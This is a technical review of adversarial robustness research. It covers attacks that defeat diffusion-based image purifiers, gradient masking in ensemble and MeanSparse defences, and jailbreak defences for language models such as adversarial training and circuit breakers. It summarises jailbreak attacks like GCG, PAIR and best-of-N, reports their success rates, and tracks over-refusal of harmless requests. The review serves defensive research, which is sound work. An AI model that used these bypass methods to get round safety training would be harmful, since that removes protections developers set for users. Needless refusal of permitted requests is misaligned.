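Nie and colleagues (2022) evaluated DiffPure using the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation backwards. This saves memory but depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead approximated the purifier with fewer, larger denoising steps and backpropagated through those directly. With this attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 74.38% to 46.84%. The accuracy of GDMP, a purifier that guides each denoising step with the original input, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%.

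GDMP's higher figure came from an attack that treated the purifier as the identity function on the backward pass. This approximation works against blurring or JPEG compression, which barely alter an image, but *Shared Vulnerabilities* shows that diffusion purifiers change even clean images too much for it to hold.

AutoAttack, the standard test, also overstated DiffPure's robustness, leaving it with 63.60% accuracy, nearly 17 points more than PGD with EoT did. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports that AutoAttack is the stronger attack against adversarially trained models, so using either attack for both kinds of defence favours one of them.

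Other teams confirmed the lower figure. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% accuracy for DiffPure under 200 steps of PGD with the full gradient, and 41.21% when the denoising steps add no further randomness. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) added losses at intermediate denoising steps and report accuracies over 20 points lower than under earlier attacks.

Even these attacks were usually tested on only one random purification of the final image. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) object that this ignores attackers who submit the same image repeatedly. If each purification has a 10% chance of producing a wrong answer, an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

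Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected both the test and the gradients. They found errors in every earlier implementation of checkpointing for these purifiers, including one in which rounding made the forward and backward passes use slightly different time steps. They then measured accuracy in two ways. The worst-case measure counts a failure if any of several purified copies is misclassified. Under majority vote, the defence classifies all the purified copies and returns the most common answer.

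| Purifier and dataset | Clean, majority vote | Attacked, worst case | Attacked, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | 91.02% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | 92.19% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet at 4/255 | 77.34% | 21.09% | 32.81% |
| GDMP, ImageNet at 4/255 | 75.0% | 20.70% | 32.83% |

These results use 10 purifications per image on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet. They cover only 256 test images, so differences of a few points mean little. Even under majority vote, the evaluation most favourable to purification, DiffPure trails the average RobustBench model by about 14 points on each dataset. It does keep some robustness, which an ordinary classifier would not. With correct gradients, adding the extra losses from *DiffAttack* left DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy unchanged on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it weakened the attack, raising accuracy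 from 32.81% to 42.21%.

Kassis and colleagues explain the collapse with a theorem that an attack through the purifier steers the diffusion model towards adversarial outputs. They describe the attacker as optimising the model's weights, but the attacker changes only the input, so the theorem is better read as describing how the fixed model responds to a chosen input.

MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. An attacker can therefore affect the output only through the guidance, but the original evaluation left out the gradient through it and reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues restored that gradient and measured robust accuracy of 2.73% in the worst case and 25.78% by majority vote.

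### Purification combined with adversarial examples

Some newer purifiers learn from adversarial examples. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) compares purifiers with adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under 20-step PGD with EoT. DiffPure kept 51.25% accuracy, a purifier with adversarial guidance kept 64.06%, and three adversarially trained networks kept between 64.95% and 66.01%. Adversarial guidance therefore brought purification close to the level of those networks, but not above it.

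Two optimisation-based methods scored much higher. AAOpt, an earlier method by the same team, searches for an image that a diffusion model rates as natural and whose difference from the input resembles a typical adversarial perturbation. It learns what these look like from generated attacks, and it scored 85.12%. TARO, which needs no adversarial examples, repeatedly moves the image towards a combination of denoised copies made at different noise levels. Its best variant scored 88.57%.

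TARO's figure is probably too high, because the attack behind it approximated the gradient through the purifier with one step. When Wesego and Rooshenas attacked the full computation with a randomised AutoAttack, the version that had kept 88.27% accuracy kept 71.09% on a sample of 128 images. TARO's two basic versions kept only about 69% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. By contrast, DiffPure, AAOpt and the purifier with adversarial guidance all did better at that budget than at 8/255 in ℓ∞, which allows much longer perturbations. Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that TARO corrects spread-out distortions less well, but a weak ℓ∞ attack would produce the same pattern.

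A hybrid of TARO and AAOpt held up better, with 87.50% accuracy under the full attack. This is well above any result on RobustBench, but it was measured on only 128 images, using its designers' own attacks. Given MimicDiffusion's drop from 92.67%, the hybrid needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

These figures don't show what purification adds to an adversarially trained classifier, because Wesego and Rooshenas used only ordinary classifiers. Kassis and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network, apparently with DiffPure in front of it, and reduced its accuracy to 0.78%. However, their attack makes smooth changes limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. The result shows that the combination fails outside the threat model used in training, but it is weak evidence about its robustness at 8/255.

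### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's "Ensemble everything everywhere" (2024) combines many predictions from one network. Unlike the purifiers, it needs some training of its own, though not on adversarial examples. The defence feeds the network a stack of noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Small classifiers attached to different layers each produce a set of class scores, and a rule called CrossMax combines them.

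CrossMax limits the influence of any one layer. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from that class's scores. Each class's final score is its k-th highest across the layers, with k = 3 in the released code. Suppose three layers score "cat" and "dog" as (2, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 20). A plain average favours dog because of the last layer. The first subtraction gives (0, −2), (0, −3) and (−20, 0), and the second changes nothing. With k = 2, cat scores 0 and dog scores −2, so the answer is cat.

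Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 without adversarial training. Targeted attacks that started from a blank image produced recognisable features of the target class, as they do with adversarially trained networks. They claimed that adding adversarial training gave the best robustness yet reported.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the released code and attacked it in stages. Each figure below is an average over ten runs on 100 test images.

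| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a version that averages the scores, copied to the real defence | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EoT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result per image, including a similar Auto-PGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

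The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came when the attacker removed CrossMax while searching for the perturbation. Perturbations found on this slightly different model fooled the real one more often than perturbations found by attacking it directly, which is a clear symptom of gradient masking. The random noise made the masking worse by covering the loss surface with spikes.

A simple check would have exposed the problem earlier. Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original evaluation, which found one only 60% of the time. They also caution that recognisable perturbations are weak evidence of robustness, since robust networks often produce them but some networks with little robustness do too.

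The first version of their own report contained an error that let perturbations reach ten times the permitted size. Fort found the error, and the figures above are from the corrected version.

This study did not re-test the adversarially trained version because its weights and training code were not public. Its robust accuracy may be much higher than 11%, since adversarial training can supply robustness that the ensemble lacks. But if the attack used in training computed gradients through CrossMax and the noise, the same masking would have weakened the examples the model trained on, as happened with ME-Net.

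Standard attacks are not a reliable test of random ensembles whose members mask their gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers with an extra network in front that resisted PGD and AutoAttack's gradient attacks, including FAB, only through gradient masking. Gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack could get around the masking in a single model, but not in a random ensemble of several such models.

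### MeanSparse

MeanSparse, the filter behind the top RobustBench entries, is a much smaller addition, and its designers intend it only for networks that are already adversarially trained. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, insert it before every activation function. They pass the training set through the network once to find the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values in each channel. At prediction time, the filter replaces any value close to the mean with the mean itself:

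$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le \alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In this formula, α sets the width of the filter. With μ = 0.5, σ = 1 and α = 0.2, every value from 0.3 to 0.7 becomes 0.5, and a value of 0.9 passes through unchanged. Amini and colleagues reason that small deviations from the mean are common and carry little information about the class, but that an attacker can combine their many small effects.

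| Track | Clean, base model | Clean, filtered | AutoAttack, base model | AutoAttack, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 93.63% | 73.71% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.54% | 95.49% | 84.97% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 75.17% | 42.67% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.92% | 78.86% | 59.56% | 62.12% |

The filter barely reduces clean accuracy and adds little computation. Adding it does not change the weights, so chance variation between training runs cannot explain the gains. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, however, it raised accuracy at 2/255 from 4.86% to 7.69%, and accuracy at 8/255 stayed at 0.0%.

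The gains may still be due to masking. Inside the filtered range, the filter's output is constant, so its derivative is zero and gradient attacks get no information from those values. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this and report two further tests, both on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 instead of the record-holding network. Under Square Attack, the filter raised accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a filter with constant output also hides small changes from an attack that uses only the model's output scores. AutoAttack's automatic warning, described in *RobustBench*, has the same weakness. It appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, so it can miss masking that also hinders Square Attack.

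The other test was an adaptive attack that avoids changing the values the filter would block. The unfiltered network kept 51.56% accuracy under 50-step PGD. The filtered one kept 53.89% under the same attack and 53.56% under the adaptive one, so most of the gain remained. But the adaptive attack still used the filter's zero derivatives. Amini and colleagues list no attack that treats the filter as the identity on the backward pass, and none that reuses adversarial images made against the unfiltered network.

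Their results also cast some doubt on the explanation for why the filter should work, because the channel mean seems to have no special importance when clean accuracy is equal. The ResNet-18 had 84.30% clean and 50.26% robust accuracy with the filter centred on zero (α = 0.15), and 84.32% and 50.37% with it centred on the mean (α = 0.2).

No independent team appears to have tested MeanSparse with an attack designed for it, and Bunzel took the 75.28% from the leaderboard without running new attacks. The identity substitution would be easy to try on the released code. If masking explains the whole gain, the filtered CIFAR-10 model is probably still about as robust as the unfiltered 73.71% model, because the filter changes the activations only slightly.

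## Language models: does the same pattern hold?

A language model writes text instead of choosing a label. Attackers mostly try to make it give answers its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that succeeds.

The pattern from image classifiers holds only partly for language models. In 2024, circuit breakers, a defence that doesn't search for attacks, beat an early form of adversarial training. In 2026, one adversarially trained model did much better than circuit breakers, though the hardest attack in that test resembled the model's own training. The clearest gains have come from combining a search for perturbations with more varied training prompts.

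### What changes when the input is text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. An attacker can raise a pixel value by 1/255 but can only replace a token with another token. PGD therefore cannot take small steps through text, and searching through possible prompts is slow.

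There is also no agreed limit on what counts as a small change to a prompt. A paraphrase or translation can replace every token and still make the same request. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that the goal differs too. An image classifier should keep its answer when the image changes slightly, whereas a language model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt.

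Researchers therefore run a list of attacks and report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Another model usually judges the answers, so results depend on the judge as well as the attacks. Instead of clean accuracy, researchers measure general ability and over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests. XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, contains 250 harmless requests.

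### Adversarial training on prompts, embeddings and hidden states

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes adversarial training as the basic defence against jailbreaks, but "not a silver bullet". A common loss, introduced with the benchmark *HarmBench* (2024), has three terms:

$$\log p(\hat y\mid\hat x)\;-\;\log p(y_s\mid\hat x)\;-\;\log p(y_u\mid x_u)$$

Here x̂ is the attacked prompt, ŷ is a harmful answer and y_s is a refusal. Minimising the loss makes the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely. The last term rewards good answers y_u to ordinary requests x_u, because otherwise the model could learn to refuse everything.

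Methods differ mainly in where they search for x̂. R2D2, the training method from *HarmBench*, searches over actual text. It uses GCG, an automated, gradient-guided attack, to keep generating new attack prompts during training.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux and Günnemann present continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs the embeddings instead. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) notes that PGD can usually find such a perturbation quickly. The perturbed embeddings rarely match real tokens, so an attacker usually couldn't type them, but Xhonneux and Günnemann report that the robustness can carry over to text attacks.

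Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) limits the ℓ2 length of the perturbation and trains the model to give a harmless answer despite it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) implements LAT with 16 PGD steps for every four weight updates.

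*MixAT* (2025) estimates that training the seven-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B costs $192 with R2D2, $20 with CAT and $8 with LAT. These estimates reflect differences in hardware and training length as well as in the searches. The next table gives the paper's results for 40 harmful requests. An attack succeeds on a request if any of seven tests, including making the request directly, gets a harmful answer.

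| Training of Zephyr-7B | Any attack succeeds | XSTest requests answered | ARC-Easy (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100.0% | 98.8% | 81.0% |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% | 80.1% |
| CAT, retrained | 67.5% | 50.0% | 78.2% |
| LAT, milder version | 97.5% | 93.2% | 50.3% |
| LAT, stronger version | 52.5% | 38.4% | 31.7% |

R2D2 resisted GCG completely but failed against other attacks and refused two-thirds of the harmless requests. The LAT results probably understate how well the method works, because the *MixAT* team trained these models itself and found them hard to tune. A released LAT version of Llama-3-8B, another small open model, did much better. It answered 63.6% of XSTest, and at least one attack succeeded on 40.0% of requests, compared with 67.5% for the team's own attempt to reproduce it.

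Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, replace the iterative search with a fixed calculation. They report that many jailbreaks work by suppressing one direction in the hidden states, which they call the refusal feature. Their method removes this feature during training and teaches the model to refuse without it. They call this adversarial training, but without the search it is close to a non-adversarial defence. It needed considerably less computation than existing adversarial training and made three models more robust.

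### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that adversarial training only repairs particular vulnerabilities. They aim instead to remove the model's ability to produce harmful output, using a method they describe as "attack-agnostic". The method changes the hidden states that lead to harmful text, so that the model breaks off or produces nonsense.

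Training uses two fixed collections of text, one harmful and one harmless. A frozen copy of the original model processes each harmful text and produces a hidden state h. The model in training produces h′ for the same text, and its rerouting loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(h,h')\big)$$

If h = (3, 4), then h′ = (4, 3) gives a loss of 0.96, and h′ = (4, −3), which is perpendicular to h, gives 0. A separate loss keeps the hidden states for harmless text close to their original values. During training, the weight on rerouting falls and the weight on preserving harmless behaviour rises. Training never searches for a prompt or perturbation that defeats the model.

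On Mistral-7B, the average attack success rate over ten tests was 76.7% for the original model, 31.7% for R2D2 and 9.8% with circuit breakers. R2D2 did better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it had trained on, with a success rate of 7.8% compared with 11.2%. On MT-Bench, a test of instruction-following scored out of 10, circuit breakers lowered the original model's score from 7.60 to 7.53, while R2D2 scored 6.00.

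The comparison was not well matched, as Zou and colleagues note that R2D2 had received only supervised fine-tuning, so it probably started from a weaker model. They report that its MT-Bench score fell by just over 8%, but its 6.00 is 21% below the 7.60 it was compared with, which also suggests a different starting point. Circuit breakers also made models refuse more often. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% with Mistral-7B and from 2.2% to 6.2% with Llama-3-8B.

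The method relies on harmful output being recognisable as a type of content. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it would not protect an ordinary image classifier, where no label is harmful in itself. This may partly explain why a defence that doesn't search for attacks during training compares better with adversarial training on language models than most such defences do on images.

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) report that stronger adaptive attacks have since bypassed circuit breakers and other published defences.

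### Circuit breakers and adversarial training compared in 2026

Hu and colleagues tested both approaches on Llama-3-8B with 100 harmful requests. They also introduced distributional adversarial training (DAT), which starts from more varied prompts. For each harmful behaviour in the training set, a diffusion language model, which can generate prompts to fit a given answer, writes 1,000 prompts. DAT keeps the 16 that work best on the undefended model and applies CAT's embedding search to them. The table gives attack success rates, with XSTest results in the last column.

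| Llama-3-8B | GCG | PAIR | BoN | Plain request, repeated | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG examples | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
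| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

PAIR and BoN are two other automated attacks. In the "any attack" column, DAT does far better than circuit breakers, but CAT and LAT do not. DAT's lead comes almost entirely from the diffusion prompts, which resemble the prompts it trained on. An attack unlike DAT's training data might expose more weaknesses.

Without DAT's diffusion prompts, adding up the other four columns shows that those attacks together succeeded on at most 17% of requests with CAT, 25% with LAT and 18% with DAT. With circuit breakers, they succeeded on at least 56%, because BoN alone succeeded that often. Adversarial training therefore has a clear advantage against these four attacks, though most of it comes from BoN.

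The adversarially trained models also answered a smaller share of the harmless XSTest requests than the original model, by about 20 percentage points. Circuit breakers appear to avoid this loss, but Hu and colleagues point out that the circuit breakers' training data included XSTest. On MT-Bench, another measure of usefulness, *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that the released circuit-breaker model scored 0.76 points above the undefended Llama-3-8B, while a version retrained from the official recipe scored 0.18 points below it.

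DAT had a similar effect on the larger Qwen2.5-14B. At least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests with DAT, compared with 93% with CAT. XSTest compliance fell from 74.8% without a defence to 46.4% with DAT. The comparison did not include circuit breakers.

### Adding adversarial training to circuit breakers

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, extended the circuit-breaker loss and then added adversarial training. Their triplet loss for harmful text is

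$$\max\big(0,\ d(h',\bar h')-d(h',h)+m\big)$$

where d is a distance and h̄′ is the average of the new harmful states. The loss moves each harmful state away from its original position and towards that average. If h′ is 3 from the average and 5 from the original, and the margin m is 4, the loss is 2. A similar term for harmless text keeps its states near their old positions and away from the harmful ones.

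The combined version adds a small network that learns to perturb the hidden states so that the model gives harmful answers. The defence then trains on these harder examples. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B. The text attack is a stronger version of GCG, and two judges scored the embedding attack.

| Defence | Text attack, HarmBench judge | Embedding attack, HarmBench judge | Embedding attack, StrongREJECT judge |
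|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 13.75% | 90.24% | 29.27% |
| Triplet loss | 0.00% | 65.85% | 12.20% |
| Triplet loss with adversarial training | 3.75% | 75.61% | 4.88% |

The triplet loss improved on circuit breakers on every measure, but adversarial training did not clearly add to it. With adversarial training, successful embedding attacks fell from five of 41 requests to two under the StrongREJECT judge, but rose from 27 to 31 under the HarmBench judge. Simko and colleagues think the HarmBench judge gives too much weight to the opening words of an answer, even when the rest is nonsense, which would be a reason to trust the StrongREJECT figures more. But the text attack succeeded slightly more often after adversarial training.

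General ability barely changed, with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, falling from 75.36% to 74.91%. This says little about over-refusal.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested a more direct combination of circuit breakers and LAT. The combination performed about as well overall as circuit breakers alone, but tended to resist some text attacks better. Neither comparison includes adversarial training alone, so neither can show that the combination beats both of its parts.

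### Adding varied prompts to the search

Combining adversarial training with more varied prompts has worked much better. In half of the training batches, *MixAT* paraphrases each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then searches for a perturbation of the paraphrase's embedding. In the other batches, it perturbs the original request. The paraphrasing works more like data augmentation, because *MixAT* picks the strategy at random instead of searching for the worst case.

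On Zephyr-7B, at least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of requests after training on paraphrases alone, 67.5% after CAT alone and 15.0% after combining the two by perturbing the paraphrases. On Llama-3-8B, the figures were 70.0%, 82.5% and 25.0%. There were only 40 requests, so each one counts for 2.5 points, but the gains from the combination are far too large to be due to a few requests. Training on paraphrases and perturbed plain requests in separate batches worked less well, leaving 22.5% of requests vulnerable on Zephyr-7B and 37.5% on Llama-3-8B.

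The DAT experiment gives a similar result. Training on the diffusion prompts without the embedding search left 88% of requests vulnerable to at least one attack, the same as CAT alone. Using both left 36% vulnerable. Training on the prompts without the search protected well against other diffusion prompts but little against BoN, which still succeeded on 88% of requests. The selected prompts had already worked on the undefended model, so even this version involved some search before training.

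A likely explanation is that an embedding search covers only the neighbourhood of each training prompt, so varied prompts cover more of the language that attackers might use. In support of this, Hu and colleagues found that increasing the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of that attack from 54% to 22%. The quality of the prompts also mattered. At equal compliance with harmless requests, training on the 16 most effective prompts gave 78% robustness, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective. Extra photographs and CutMix similarly helped adversarial training on images.

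The combination does not solve over-refusal. On Zephyr-7B, the MixAT model answered 74.0% of XSTest prompts, more than the CAT model's 50.0%. But on Llama-3-8B, the MixAT model answered 40.0%, compared with 98.0% for the original model and 84.4% after training on paraphrases alone. The 98.0% is much higher than the 66.0% that Hu and colleagues measured for the undefended model, so the two papers evidently scored the test differently.

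Giving more weight to difficult examples can also improve adversarial training. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average loss with

$$\tau\,\log\Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{L_i/\tau}\Big)$$

For losses of 1, 1 and 4, the ordinary average is 2. With τ = 1, the new value is 3.0 and the hardest example gets 91% of the weight, compared with 40% when τ = 10. The method adjusts τ during training and leaves the search unchanged.

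The gains were largest where the original training had left many weaknesses. On Mistral-7B, reweighting lowered the average attack success rate against CAPO from 44.12% to 20.63%, while general usefulness stayed similar. CAPO is a variant of CAT that needs no ordinary requests in its training data. On Llama-3-8B, reweighting lowered the rate against MixAT from 3.1% to 1.25%, but with only 40 requests, the difference could be chance. One reweighted CAT model reached a 0% attack success rate but scored only 65% on a set of simple harmless questions, so part of its apparent robustness may come from refusing too much.

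Varying the perturbations is another way to cover more attacks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that earlier LAT methods repeatedly produce similar harmful answers during training. Their method searches for several perturbations at once and favours those that move the hidden states far and in different directions. It does this by maximising the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Two shifts of length 3 score 4.2 if they point the same way and 6 if they are perpendicular. They report better resistance to jailbreaks on three small open models without excessive refusals. They compared the method with LAT and three related defences, so the result does not show whether it beats circuit breakers.
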